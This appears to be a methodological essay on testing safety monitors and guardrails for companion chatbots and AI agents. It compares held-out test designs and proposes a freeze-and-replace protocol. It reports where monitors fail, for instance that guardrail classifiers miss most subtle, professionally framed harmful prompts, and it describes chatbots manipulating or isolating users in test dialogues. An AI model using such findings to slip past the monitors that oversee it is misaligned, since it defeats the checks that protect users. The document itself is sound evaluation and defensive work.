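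The 59.4% comes from the most sensitive of several versions. The developers compared three supervisor prompts on the same conversations. The prompt with full definitions of each harm caught 59.4% of violations, the one with brief keywords caught 46.9%, and the one with only the names of the harms caught 29.7%. The developers also tried four underlying models. Llama Scout caught 59.4% of violations, Llama 3.1 8B caught 50.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4 caught 45.3%. Llama Guard 4, which was trained to detect general safety hazards, caught none.

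The published account describes no held-out set and no blinding of the annotator. It gives a single period, January to August 2025, for both development and testing, so a reader can't tell whether the team chose the detailed prompt as its headline prompt before or after seeing the scores. Choosing the highest-scoring prompt may have added a few points to the sensitivity, but it is unlikely to explain the 30-point gap between the detailed prompt and the bare list of names.

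The limitations section says the developers had not yet looked for patterns in the missed violations, which they call a crucial next step. Patching a control to catch the cases it missed can push it to 100% on its own test, but such patching probably contributed little to this score. Once the developers have analyzed the misses and improved the prompt, they will need new conversations to test it.

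The developers left the benchmark and the prompts that generated it out of their public code repository so that future language models would not train on them, a precaution many teams skip. However, the paper contradicts this elsewhere by describing the benchmark as openly available. Withholding the cases helps keep them out of training data, but it doesn't prevent the developers from tuning SHIELD to the cases, since they still have them. It also prevents outsiders from checking the labels, which matters more when a single person assigned them.

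The overlap is even closer in a small study of a second companion supervisor. Rath, Armstrong and Gorman (2025), in *AI Chaperones Are (Really) All You Need to Prevent Parasocial Relationships*, used the language model Claude to write the cases and to judge them. Claude wrote 30 dialogues of 20 messages each. In ten, the user formed a one-sided attachment to the chatbot (a parasocial relationship). In another ten, the chatbot flattered the user without such an attachment, and the last ten had neither problem. Claude then read each dialogue one message at a time and judged five times at each step whether it showed a parasocial relationship.

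When all five answers had to be yes before the system blocked a conversation, it got all 30 dialogues right. When three were enough, it also blocked six of the ten flattering dialogues, and accuracy fell to 80%. When one was enough, accuracy fell to 60%. Rath and colleagues conclude from these data that unanimity, the default, was the right choice. Because this conclusion rests on the 30 dialogues, they aren't independent evidence that a unanimous vote will work on others, though it may be the right choice for these. Even if they were independent, catching ten out of ten is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 74%.

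The dialogues also seem to have been easy. In the parasocial ones, all five answers were yes for 97 of the chatbot's 100 messages, and the system blocked the conversation after about two messages on average. It blocked one because of the user's opening message, which said that the chatbot was the only source they still trusted. Yet Rath and colleagues motivate the work by noting that parasocial cues often emerge gradually. Nguyen and colleagues found that signs of overreliance came and went in conversations donated by real users, and recommended responding to recurring patterns instead of isolated signals. A model asked to write a parasocial dialogue apparently puts the signs in nearly every message, where the same model can easily find them.

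### Adding rules after a freeze

AgentTrust checks actions that AI agents are about to take with software tools, such as deleting a file or sending data to a website, then allows each one, warns about it, blocks it or refers it to a person. Most of its decisions come from 170 hand-written rules that match patterns in the text of a command. AgentTrust is not a chatbot control, but a banned-phrase list for a companion bot works in much the same way, so AgentTrust is a useful example of what happens to a test score as a developer keeps adding rules.

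Yang developed the rules with the help of 300 scenarios, and later ran the old versions of the software on the current scenarios. Accuracy here is the share of scenarios that received the right verdict:

| Version | Rules | Accuracy on the 300 scenarios |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.2.0 | 22 | 44.3% |
| 0.3.0 | 68 | 94.0% |
| 0.3.1 | 86 | 97.7% |
| 0.4.0 | 170 | 97.0% |

The version with 22 rules scored no better than software that allowed everything, which would be right in 133 of the 300 scenarios (44.3%). The next version added 46 rules and broader patterns, and got about 150 more scenarios right. That is roughly three scenarios per new rule, so most of the rules can't have been patches for single cases. But scenarios by one author tend to share commands and phrasing, so a rule that fixes three of them may still match little outside the set.

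Between versions 0.3.1 and 0.4.0, at the end of the table, the number of rules nearly doubled and the score fell by 0.7 points. With only seven errors left to fix, the 300 scenarios could no longer show whether new rules helped.

Yang directly measured one form of fitting to the test. Some scenarios have an agent send data to invented addresses such as evil.com and attacker.com, and four rules did nothing except match these names. Removing those rules lowered accuracy from 97.0% to 95.0%, a difference of six scenarios. The rules would have been close to useless against real attackers, who don't usually use such obvious names. Yang moved them to a separate file, left them out of the product and reported 95.0% as the headline result. The developer of a companion control could do the same check for rules that match a fictional user's name or a phrase the case writer often used.

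To find out whether the rules had overfitted the first set, Yang froze the rules at version 0.4.0 and then wrote 630 more scenarios in five batches. They covered many tools and programming languages missing from the first set. Yang calls this set independent, but it is independent only in the sense that it was written separately from the rules, since Yang alone wrote the system and both sets. The procedure was sound up to this point, but when a scenario exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the scenario in the test.

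The patched system got 96.7% of the 630 scenarios right. Yang states in both the abstract and the results section that the 96.7% is not a zero-shot result, meaning it doesn't measure how the system does on cases it hasn't been adapted to. The same paper's comparison with other systems gives a figure of 95.4% for the same 630 scenarios. Accuracy was 100% on two of the batches, one of which consisted of 30 commands that Yang had disguised specifically to defeat pattern-matching. Patching could easily produce a perfect score on a batch like that, although the published results don't show whether it did.

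Readers need to know what share of the 630 scenarios the frozen rules got right before the first patch, but Yang did not publish that number. Readers can't work it out from the size of the rule list either, because the paper gives 170 rules for both the frozen version and the one tested. If patches corrected 63 scenarios, the first score was about 87%. If they corrected 200, it was about 65%. Both scores are compatible with the reported 96.7%, but they would lead to very different decisions about whether to rely on the system.

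Someone may be able to recover the missing score by running version 0.4.0 on the 630 scenarios, provided that the released version contains the rules as they were at the freeze. The software and scenarios are public, and Yang gives instructions for running old versions on the original 300 scenarios. Yang could have avoided the problem by recording the first score before changing anything, which would have taken no extra work and left the later patches just as useful.

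### Held-out dialogues from the same generator

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CompanionSafe*, tested companion chatbots over several rounds of conversation and then trained a guardrail on the failures. They didn't define the harms themselves. They took 13 categories from earlier research on companion bots, including control, manipulation, disregard for the user and infidelity. Language models did most of the rest:

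1. Claude Opus 5 broke the 13 categories down into 135 specific bad behaviours, which the researchers reviewed by hand.
2. GPT-4o turned these into 1,300 settings. Each has a user with a background and a state of mind, a companion character to suit that user, and a scenario aimed at one of the behaviours.
3. Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user and kept pressing for the target behaviour. The chatbot under test saw only its character description and the conversation, so it did not know which behaviour the test was after.
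4. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled each dialogue safe or unsafe and cited the offending replies.

The researchers tested ten chatbots in every setting, with dialogues of one, three, five and seven rounds. The average unsafe rate rose from 9.8% after one round to 28.1% after seven. In 84% of the unsafe seven-round dialogues, the chatbot's first reply had been acceptable. A benchmark of single replies, like SHIELD's, can't detect such failures.

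The rates depend heavily on the simulated user. In a pilot, the unsafe rate was 5.1% with GPT-4o mini as the user and 18.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Liao and colleagues chose Gemini because it provoked the most failures. That choice is sensible for finding faults and for comparing chatbots under equal pressure, but 28.1% is therefore not an estimate of how often companion bots behave unsafely with real users.

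The guardrail, CompanionGuard, is a version of Llama Guard 3 that the researchers trained on these failures. For each unsafe dialogue, they found the first offending reply. They used the conversation up to and including that reply as an unsafe example, and the conversation up to the chatbot's previous reply as a safe one. This gave 17,703 examples, 16,846 for training and 857 for testing.

Whether the 857 test examples were new to the guardrail depends on how the researchers split the data. They call the split "group-level" but do not define a group, and the published numbers are consistent with two readings. If a group is a single dialogue, the test dialogues were new, but most of their scenarios and characters were not. The 1,300 settings produced 10,561 unsafe examples, about eight per setting, so a typical test dialogue would have shared its user, character and scenario with several dialogues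 in the training data. If a group is a whole setting, the test covered about 60 settings that the guardrail had never seen.

Even in the better case, the test examples would have had much in common with the training data. Each of the 135 target behaviours appears in about ten settings, so most of the behaviours were probably in the training data too. The same model played every user, and the same judge wrote every label. The researchers also used the 857 examples to choose which of three base models to train, which is a mild form of tuning to the test.

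On these examples, CompanionGuard had an accuracy of 73.5% and a false-alarm rate of 27%. It caught 390 of the 528 violations (74%), as calculated from those two figures and the published F1 score, which combines sensitivity and predictive value.

The false-alarm rate is hard to interpret, for two reasons. First, every safe example comes from a dialogue that turned unsafe at the next reply, so the set contains no conversation that stayed harmless, and ordinary chat might produce far fewer false alarms. Second, the judge had instructions to ignore any violation except the one each dialogue was meant to provoke, while CompanionGuard had to look for all 13 kinds. If a companion became controlling in a dialogue about misinformation, the label could still be "safe", and a correct alarm would count as a false one.

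Claude Sonnet 5, the judge, wrote all the labels, and its results suggest that knowing the target behaviour affected them. It had agreed closely with human annotators when it had this information. When the researchers gave it CompanionGuard's instructions instead, it agreed with only 72% of its own labels.

Liao and colleagues then did something that the tests of SHIELD and AgentTrust lack. They ran the guardrail, with no further training, on two collections of real companion conversations that other teams had gathered and labelled. For the first collection, the published accuracy and F1 score are again enough to work out the counts:

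| Test set | Accuracy | Violations caught | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Their own simulated dialogues | 73.5% | 390 of 528 (74%) | 89 of 329 (27%) |
| Real conversations from another team | 73.5% | 133 of 420 (32%) | 81 of 971 (8%) |

On the real conversations, accuracy is the same to one decimal place, but sensitivity is less than half as high. Accuracy stayed the same because 69.8% of the real conversations were safe, and CompanionGuard raised no alarm on most of them. A control that never raised an alarm would therefore have been 69.8% accurate.

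The second collection has 2,123 Replika conversations that users shared on Reddit. The F1 score there implies a sensitivity between 42% and 54%. Naming the right category of harm was even harder. The average F1 score across categories fell from 68 on the simulated dialogues to 19 on the first collection and 42 on the second, although the second has fewer categories.

Not all of this drop is overfitting. CompanionGuard raised fewer true and false alarms on the real conversations, so a lower threshold might recover some of the lost sensitivity. The other teams may also have judged differently what counts as unsafe. CompanionGuard beat the untrained Llama Guard 3 with the same policy on both collections. The researchers conclude from this that its training carries over to real conversations, and to some extent it does. But a company that read only the in-house result would expect the guardrail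 to catch about three violations in four, and on the first real collection it caught about one in three.

### Feasibility, faults and comparisons

Some conclusions don't depend on who wrote the cases. SHIELD flagged 38 violations that Llama Guard 4 missed, which is enough to show that a written prompt can make an ordinary language model detect some subtle relational harms. Another team's cases might give a sensitivity of 40% or 80%, but they wouldn't change this finding.

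If a control misses a clear violation, the fault is real even if the control's developer wrote the case. For example, Yang found in an error analysis that AgentTrust did not fully decode commands hidden under several layers of disguise. A developer can fix such a fault without knowing how common it is, but can't conclude that few other faults remain.

Comparing versions of one system can also be informative if the developers had the same chance to fit each version to the cases. Yang switched off the part of AgentTrust that decodes disguised commands. On the 630 scenarios, the share of dangerous actions that AgentTrust failed to stop rose from 6.4% to 15.7%. On the original 300, where few commands were disguised, nothing changed.

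Switching off another part, which looks for dangerous sequences of individually harmless actions, made no difference on either set. Yang points out that this reflects a gap in the tests, since every scenario was a single action.

Comparisons with other developers' systems are less fair. AgentTrust got 95.4% of the 630 scenarios right, compared with 85.1% for the general-purpose language model DeepSeek-V3. But AgentTrust had rules written for scenarios in that set, while DeepSeek-V3 had only a short prompt. CompanionGuard also had an advantage over GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, because only CompanionGuard was trained on examples of the same kind as the test, 16,846 of them. It still scored slightly below both models on F1 for telling safe from unsafe, and was clearly ahead only at naming the category of harm.

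None of these designs gives a trustworthy figure for new conversations, and the error usually makes the control look better than it is. The typical size of this error is unknown for chatbots. The nearest evidence comes from questionnaires and checklists that clinicians and courts use to predict violence. *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment*, a 2013 meta-analysis of 83 studies with 30,165 participants, found better predictive performance when one of a tool's designers was among a study's authors. The effect was not robust, as it was no longer clear when the researchers grouped medium-risk people with low-risk people.

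Besides bias, another possible explanation is that designers, who know their tools well, apply them more carefully than other people do. The same could happen with a chatbot supervisor if its developers know which model and settings suit it and a customer does not. Their result would then be accurate for their own use but higher than the customer would get.

Reviewers of risk assessment tools treat studies by a tool's developers with caution. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (2025) calls for independent replication but stresses that this does not imply suspicion of misconduct. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (2022) goes further and excludes studies by tool designers from its main analysis, which removed 9 of the 36 studies found. No studies remained for two tools, ORAS and OASys, because only their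 developers had validated them.

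## Tests written after the rules were fixed

AgentTrust's developer froze the rules and wrote new scenarios, but then patched the rules before publishing a score, so outsiders can't tell how well the frozen rules did. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the best-documented example of keeping the score from before any patches. It describes isloss, a program unrelated to safety that checks whether a conversation is preserved when translated from one company's model interface to another's.

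Applications often reach a model through translating software, which can lose information without any error message. For example, when an agent's command fails, the original format marks the result as an error, but some translators drop the mark, so the model gets no sign of the failure. isloss compares the conversation before and after translation using 27 fixed rules. Thirteen describe possible defects, six describe losses and other details that it only notes, and eight describe harmless changes of format. Like a chatbot control, it has to flag real faults and leave acceptable variation alone, so testing it requires cases of both kinds.

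### Keeping the case writers away from the rules

Liu and colleagues organised their test cases into twenty numbered sets. They used Sets 1 to 8 while writing the rules, and aimed several of these at gaps that the previous round of rules had left. After they fixed the primary rules, language-model agents wrote the held-out sets from the companies' published specifications, without access to the checker's code. Each case contains either a planted fault or a permitted change. A fault counts only if the edit altered the translated conversation, and 2 of the 36 edits in the first held-out fault set did not.

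The appendices give enough detail to compare the sets:

| Sets | Use | Faults found | Permitted changes flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1–8 | Development | 140 of 177 (79.1%) | 6 of 36 |
| 9–14 | Main held-out test | 95 of 125 (76.0%) | 2 of 100 |
| 15–16 | Voided | 36 of 48 (75.0%) | 1 of 36 |
| 17–20 | Later held-out sets | 65 of 95 (68.4%) | 3 of 70 |

All six false alarms in the development row came from cases the researchers had already logged as defective or disputed. Without those cases, the count is 0 of 30.

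The score fell by 3 points between development and the main held-out test. Chance alone could produce that drop, because if the cases are independent, the 95% interval runs from a gain of about 6 points to a loss of about 13. The development score is some reassurance that the researchers didn't fit the rules very closely to the development cases. Rules patched to catch every missed case would have scored close to 100% on Sets 1 to 8, but these rules still missed 37 faults there.

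Scores on the later sets were 11 points below the development score, but the sets also differ in difficulty. In the main test, isloss found 82% of the faults in one set, 86% in another and 63% in the third. A spread that wide would occur only about 2% of the time if all three were equally hard. A single set of a few dozen cases can therefore mislead even when everyone has followed the procedure. Liu and colleagues had set a target of 80% for the first held-out fault set, and isloss met it by finding 28 of 34 faults. They could have stopped there and published that result in good faith, but over all five held-out fault sets isloss found 160 of 220, or 72.7%.

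They voided Sets 15 and 16 because a script had generated the cases, when the procedure required someone to design them from the specifications. They made this decision before scoring the sets, and they published the scores anyway. Adding the voided faults to the main test would have moved the result from 76.0% to 75.7%, so the exclusion did not flatter the checker. (Four of the voided cases crashed the program. Counting crashes as detections would give 40 of 48.)

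Liu and colleagues wrote Sets 17 to 20 while trying out repairs. Their procedure allows a repair to be measured only on a blind set written after it, not on a set used to devise it. The figures in the table all come from the frozen rules, and the 76.0% doesn't reflect any repairs. The paper reports the scores of the repaired versions only in its replication archive, so a reader of the paper alone can't tell whether the repairs helped.

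Two further checks suggest that the cases written by language-model agents were not unusually easy, although such cases might be unlike anything that happens in practice. On a separate kit designed by people, isloss found 37 of 40 faults and raised no false alarms on ten permitted changes. It also found 45 of 57 bugs that the researchers had reproduced from public reports. Fourteen of those reports had appeared in the 50 hours after the researchers fixed the rules, and isloss found ten of the bugs they described. That is a very small sample, but nobody could have written the rules with those bugs in mind. The operator of a companion bot could run the same kind of test with user complaints that arrive after the rules are fixed.

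### What the developers had read before the freeze

A freeze also stops developers from adjusting a control to each test. In *SpecGuard*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran one frozen configuration of a conversation monitor on 10,075 dialogues from three public benchmarks. SpecGuard looks for conversations in which a user obtains harmful help from a chatbot, possibly over several messages. After each exchange, it records which of 15 facts hold, such as whether the user has a harmful aim and whether the reply refuses. It raises an alarm when the facts match one of ten forbidden patterns, six of which span two consecutive exchanges. Every pattern requires a substantive reply, so the user's words alone never trigger an alarm. Fixed text-matching rules extract the facts, and no part of the monitor is a trained model.

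| Benchmark | Dialogues | Positive cases caught | False alarms | F1 | Best F1 among four other monitors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 3,602 | 98.4% | 2.8% | 0.981 | 0.759 |
| SafeDialBench, English | 3,639 | 96.9% | 10.7% | 0.942 | 0.652 |
| SafeMTData | 2,834 | 90.7% | 3.6% | 0.939 | 0.717 |

The English false-alarm rate is 10.7%, almost four times the Chinese rate. A team that could still change the rules would have been tempted to tighten the English ones and report the new rate instead. Li and colleagues left the configuration unchanged, so the 10.7% reflects the original rules.

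The comparison with the other four monitors is less informative than it looks. All five received the same dialogues, but SpecGuard could combine facts from different exchanges, while the others judged each exchange separately. SafeMTData also counts complete attempts to manipulate a chatbot as positive cases, even when they end in a refusal, so catching one doesn't always mean catching a bad reply.

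Unlike the held-out sets for isloss, these benchmarks were not new cases written for a frozen control, so how far the scores can be trusted depends on what the developers had read beforehand. Li and colleagues name three sources: safety policies, earlier studies of manipulation over several turns, and example dialogues from the collections WildChat-1M, MTID-train and WildGuardMix. They used the example dialogues to write and check the text-matching rules. None of the three collections is one of the test benchmarks, but in describing the development data, Li and colleagues do not mention searching for dialogues that appear in both the collections and the benchmarks. They also do not say when they froze the control or whether earlier versions had already been run on the benchmarks.

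Even without any overlap, the style of the cases may have been familiar. SafeMTData's positive cases all come from one published method of manipulation, which Li and colleagues discuss among the known methods. The results are good evidence that one set of rules can work on several existing collections in two languages, but weaker evidence about new conversations.

### Keeping the labels away from the system

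The isloss developers kept the rules from the case writers. Hiding the right answers from the system under test and the people running it can be just as useful. Gai, Zhang and Huang (2026) did this in *ExplainRoute* for programming tutors that should ask a learner questions without giving the answer away. Their data pair learners' explanations of lines of Java code with an expert's explanation and a score for how closely the two agree.

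The researchers kept 443 explanations, covering 11 lines of code, out of development. Five versions of the tutor each responded to all 443, giving 2,215 responses. The program generating the responses never loaded the expert explanations or scores. When it had finished, it computed a hash of the output files, which is a short string calculated from their contents. Almost any change to the files would produce a different hash, so anyone with the original hash can check whether the files have changed. The analysis loaded the expert scores only after the hash was computed.

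The most elaborate version first diagnosed the learner's understanding, then chose between an open request for an explanation and a more pointed question. A language model acting as judge rated it 4.52 out of 5, compared with 4.60 and 4.66 for versions that always used the same kind of question. Three teaching assistants who rated a smaller sample also found no reliable advantage. The diagnosis was poor: of 265 explanations with low expert scores, it marked only 26 as incorrect. Gai and colleagues did not change the prompt and rerun the tutors to replace the unfavourable result, although a team that had seen the scores could have kept adjusting the prompt until the elaborate version came out ahead.

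The researchers reran the judge because a length limit had cut off all 465 of its answers before any rating appeared. They raised the limit, repeated the same 465 judgements, and kept and disclosed the failed run. The rerun was acceptable because nobody had seen a rating, so nobody could have been choosing between a good result and a bad one. Repeating a run after reading its score would allow that choice, even if the stated reason were also technical.

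The dataset was already public, so the language models behind the tutors may have been trained on the expert explanations, which sealing the run can't prevent. The researchers also reached the models under internal service names that do not identify a fixed version, so an outsider can't repeat the run exactly. A prompted supervisor for a companion bot can have the same version problem if it uses another company's model. Hashing the prompt proves that it has not changed, but the company may update the model during the test. The developers should ask for a dated model version if the provider offers one, and record when each case ran.

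Smaller errors often turn up after a freeze, too. Liu and colleagues froze their primary rules but later found a mistake in the code that reassembles streamed replies, and corrected nine lines. They repeated the affected analyses and published the old and new counts. The held-out scores did not change, but in a separate analysis the number of altered replies fell from 402 to 391. Such corrections are sometimes unavoidable, and publishing both counts lets readers see how much they mattered.

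### New cases and new rules

The tests of isloss and SpecGuard use new cases under rules the developers already knew. Good results on such tests are weak evidence of how well a control would handle a rule its developers had never considered.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BABELSAFE*, used a language model to extract safety rules from 17 regulatory sources covering 13 language settings. For each rule, they generated requests that break it and closely matched requests that comply. They trained a safety model, BabelGuard, on 31,000 of the roughly 51,000 cases. The larger of its two versions lets users supply their own rule along with the text it has to judge.

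A model that accepts a new rule may still apply it badly. To measure this, a tester could leave some rules and all their cases out of training, then score the model on each of those cases with and without the text of the relevant rule. If supplying the text makes little difference, the model is probably relying on a general sense of what is unsafe.

Real cases under a new rule would probably be harder than those in this collection. The whole collection came from one generation process, so its style would be familiar to the model even if the rule were not. Zhao and colleagues also kept a case only if at least four of five language models agreed on its label. Dropping disputed cases makes the labels more reliable but also removes many of the conversations that would be difficult for a control.

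The difference between a new case and a new rule matters when an operator changes the policy. Suppose the companion bot's policy already forbids encouraging a user to drop friends. A reply that does this in an unexpected way is a new case under a known rule. If the operator then adds a rule against using the user's affection to sell a subscription, a banned-phrase list will catch almost nothing under that rule until someone writes new entries. A prompted supervisor can start applying the rule as soon as it is in the policy text, but how well it does so is an open question. To find out in advance, the tester can withhold a few complete rules from the developers in the same way. The report needs to give the results for those rules separately, because an average over all the cases would mostly reflect the familiar rules.

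Neither kind of test can expose a harm that the policy leaves out, because the test writers take their cases from the policy. Liu and colleagues are among the few to have measured this gap. They collected 125 public reports of translation problems and found that their rules covered 99 of them. Of the rest, three described legitimate changes and 23 fell outside the checker's scope. If isloss finds about 76% of the faults in scope, it would find about 62% of the genuine problems in that collection. This estimate is rough because the reports came mainly from one translator. For a companion bot, a tester could get a similar figure by collecting complaints and counting how many describe something the policy doesn't mention.

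### The freeze-and-replace protocol

These examples suggest a procedure that a small team could follow. The steps below apply it to a prompted supervisor that stops the companion bot from isolating its users.

1. **Write the policy.** This is the pair of lists described earlier, of forbidden and permitted behaviour.

2. **Freeze the control and the scoring code.** The developers hash the frozen files, including the program that counts the results, and send the hashes to somebody outside the team, because a hash that stays with its owner proves little about dates. They also write down which figures they will report and what counts as a technical failure.

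3. **Have other people write the cases.** The writers receive the policy but not the supervisor's prompt or its past mistakes. One might invent a bot that proposes a "special evening" whenever the user has plans with someone else. The same writer then makes an acceptable twin, in which the bot proposes the evening for a night when the user is free. Zhao and colleagues used a similar method for 1,000 unsafe replies, rewriting each one to comply with the rule while keeping its length, tone and level of detail. A control that reacts only to a suspicious tone will do badly on such pairs.

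4. **Label the cases before the run.** The supervisor judges finished replies, so annotators can settle every label before anyone knows its verdicts. This is impossible if the developers have trained the safe behaviour into the chatbot itself, because the replies don't exist until the test runs. The annotators then label the replies afterwards, without knowing which version wrote them.

5. **Run the test once.** If the connection fails halfway, the tester keeps the incomplete results, repeats only what failed and records the reason.

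6. **Report every result.** That includes cases on which the supervisor crashed, sets that somebody voided, and figures that missed their targets.

7. **Move the used set into development.** The developers may now read every miss and write whatever rules they like. The set can no longer measure a new version, but it remains useful for checking that a change hasn't broken something that used to work.

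8. **Write a new set for the next version.** The tester runs the old frozen version on it too.

The last step matters because sets differ in difficulty, as they did for isloss. In this invented example, each set contains 100 violations and the table shows how many each version caught:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Version 1 | 78 | 71 |
| Version 2 | 96 | 80 |

The developers froze version 1 before anyone wrote Set A, and published its score of 78. They then studied Set A and built version 2, which catches 96 of the same violations. That score is almost no evidence of how version 2 performs on new conversations. On Set B, version 2 catches 80 violations and version 1 catches 71, a gain of 9 points on identical cases. The published scores, 78 on Set A and 80 on Set B, differ by only 2 points because Set B is harder. Version 1 is a fair comparison because its developers froze it before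 Set B existed. Results on the acceptable twins need a separate table, since a supervisor can always catch more violations by raising more alarms.

A team can avoid much of the difference in difficulty by having the writers produce one large pool after the first freeze. The tester divides the pool at random by scenario and opens one portion for each version. The unopened portions stay useful as long as the developers haven't seen them, but they become less relevant if the policy changes or users start talking to the bot in new ways. A pool meant to last for three versions is therefore more realistic than one meant to last for ten.

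### What to publish with the score

A reader who sees only "80% of violations caught" can't tell whether the figure came from Set B or from a set the developers had already studied. In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) offer a reporting framework that would give readers this information. They built it from a review of 52 papers on evaluation practice and refined it through interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff. It covers how evaluators designed a test, what they fixed before running it, what happened during the run, and who can use the data later.

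For the companion supervisor, the most relevant items are these:

- **Splits.** How many sets exist, who wrote each one and from what material, how the tester divided users and scenarios, and which sets the developers had read before the freeze. SpecGuard's list of development sources is a partial example.
- **Revisions.** The version behind each score, every change after the freeze, and every voided or repeated run. Liu and colleagues publish a long table of corrections, some of which lowered their own results. In one, the false-alarm count for the first set of permitted changes rose from 0 to 1 out of 28.
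- **Access.** Who has seen the cases and labels, where an outsider can get them, and whether anybody still maintains the test.

Some of this has to exist before the run. Ghosh and colleagues include only items that published material is likely to contain, because asking for more could discourage evaluators. They leave advance commitments to linked records such as preregistrations, which are dated public plans. A preregistration is also the natural place for the hashes.

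Current practice falls far short. Ghosh and colleagues applied their framework to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 AI models. For 96.5% of model-benchmark-measure combinations, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Most of these benchmarks test general ability, so the figures for companion controls could be better or worse.

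Replacing the test set after each version also eases the conflict SHIELD's developers faced between keeping a benchmark out of training data and letting outsiders check its labels. The team can publish each set after the developers have used it and keep the next one private. Outsiders can then check old labels and rerun old versions without compromising the next test.

### Cost, and failures that can't wait

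The main drawback of new cases is the time they take. Writing 200 conversations at 15 minutes each takes 50 hours, and three annotators spending five minutes on each conversation add another 50. A team that rewrites its prompt several times a day can't do this for every draft, but the development set is good enough for choosing between drafts. The team needs new cases when it wants to publish a figure or make a decision that depends on one, which may happen only a few times a year.

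Language models can write cases much faster than people. In the held-out sets for isloss, agents wrote harder cases than those in the human-designed kit, judging by the share of faults found (160 of 220 compared with 37 of 40). The same may not be true of companion conversations, where a model asked for a manipulative reply can easily write an obvious one. A set with cases from both people and models would show whether the control does better on one kind.

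A more serious objection is that it would be irresponsible to leave users exposed to a known failure in order to keep a test clean. If the supervisor let through a reply urging a user to stop answering calls from a worried sister, for example, the developers could fix the prompt within an hour.

The protocol doesn't require developers to delay patching a failure found during the test, because the freeze applies only to the copy under test. They should patch the live system at once, while the frozen copy finishes its run, and then measure the patched version on new cases. Delaying the patch wouldn't protect the test set anyway, because the developers have already read the failure.

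A hurried patch can cause new harm. If the new instruction blocks any reply that supports ignoring a relative's calls, it will also block sound advice to someone whose relative is abusive. Running the patched version on all the test sets already used takes minutes and may catch this kind of mistake before release.

Until a new test set is ready, the published score describes the old version. The operator could write, "Version 1 caught 78 of 100 violations in a blind test. Version 1.1 fixes one serious failure found in that test and has not yet been blind tested." If the patch covers only one narrow situation, the old figure is probably still close to accurate for the new version, since the patch will affect few future conversations. If the developers have rewritten half the policy prompt, the old figure is very weak evidence about the new version, and a new test set is urgently needed.

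## Comparisons of published prompts with newly written ones

Unlike a team that follows the freeze-and-replace protocol, a company choosing among other people's controls usually doesn't know what the developers had read before each test. It can, however, run each control on published test prompts and on new, unpublished ones, then compare the scores. A much lower score on the new prompts may come from leakage or tuning, or the new prompts may be a different kind of test.

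### Ten guardrails on old and new prompts

A November 2025 comparison of ten open guardrail classifiers shows that these explanations are hard to tell apart. The classifiers, which label text as safe or unsafe, came from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and Allen AI. The comparison used 1,300 published prompts and 145 new ones. The published prompts mostly state a harmful aim openly or use well-known tricks, while the new ones tend to place a doubtful request in a plausible professional or personal setting. Annotators agreed closely on the new labels (κ = 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement).

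The comparison gives separate scores for nine of the ten models, and all nine scored lower on the new prompts than on the published ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate model overall, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell the least, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

With 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points. Chance can't explain a fall of 57 points, but it could explain Granite's fall of 6.5. The 95% interval for Granite runs from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of about 15.

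The author concluded that the models may have overfitted to public benchmarks, possibly through training leakage, and recommended judging guardrails mainly by how well they generalise. In the limitations section, the author acknowledged that leakage is unproven and that the gap could also be explained by distribution shift, where the new cases differ in kind from the ones a control was built on, for example in topic, phrasing or difficulty.

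### Harmless prompts and the size of the gap

The two groups of prompts also had very different shares of violations. The published group contained about 500 harmless prompts and 800 that a guardrail should flag. The new group contained 10 harmless prompts and 135 to flag. (The source table, as published in November 2025, adds up to 1,545 prompts instead of the stated 1,445, but the accuracy figures fit 1,445.)

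A larger share of the new prompts warrant an alarm, and this difference alone can create a large gap in scores. A program that never raised an alarm would score 38% on the published prompts and 7% on the new ones. A program that always raised an alarm would rise from 62% to 93% and appear to generalise better than any real model.

Sensitivity doesn't depend on the share of harmless prompts. The comparison doesn't report it separately for published and new prompts, but it can be estimated from each model's overall results on harmful and harmless prompts. The estimates for the new prompts could be off by a few points, because they assume that each model handled the ten harmless new prompts about as well as the other harmless prompts.

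| Guardrail | Reported fall in accuracy | Violations caught, published | Violations caught, new |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 points | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 points | 85% | 38% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 points | 33% | 25% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 points | 22% | 19% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 points | 50% | 48% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B missed about four in five violations among both the published and the new prompts, so nearly all of its reported fall comes from the shortage of harmless prompts in the new group. Qwen3Guard's fall reflects a real drop in detection, from nine in ten of the published violations to three in ten of the new ones.

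The gap is a bad way to rank guardrails because it can be small whether a guardrail works well or badly on both groups of prompts. In the table, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B missed about half the violations in each group and handled only 66% of harmless prompts correctly, compared with 91% for Qwen3Guard. It caught more of the new violations than Qwen3Guard, but a guardrail that flags more prompts will usually catch more violations.

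A fairer ranking compares sensitivity on new prompts at the same false-alarm rate. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) made this comparison in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* for monitors that read a chatbot's internal activity. They reworded existing harmful and harmless requests, then set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged the same number of harmless requests as the chatbot refused. At that rate, monitors reading the chatbot's state just before it replied caught 44% of harmful requests, while the chatbot refused 32%.

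### Large gaps without leaked prompts

Qwen3Guard's fall is still unexplained, though the deliberate subtlety of the new prompts may have contributed. Their author also acknowledged a possible bias towards styles expected to succeed. Across all the models, the error rate was 97% on new prompts framed as business requests, compared with 9% to 28% on the categories of JailbreakBench, a published collection of mostly blunt requests. But the models also got 55% and 57% wrong on the two other published collections, which supplied 700 of the 800 published violations, so publication had evidently not made those prompts easy for most of the models.

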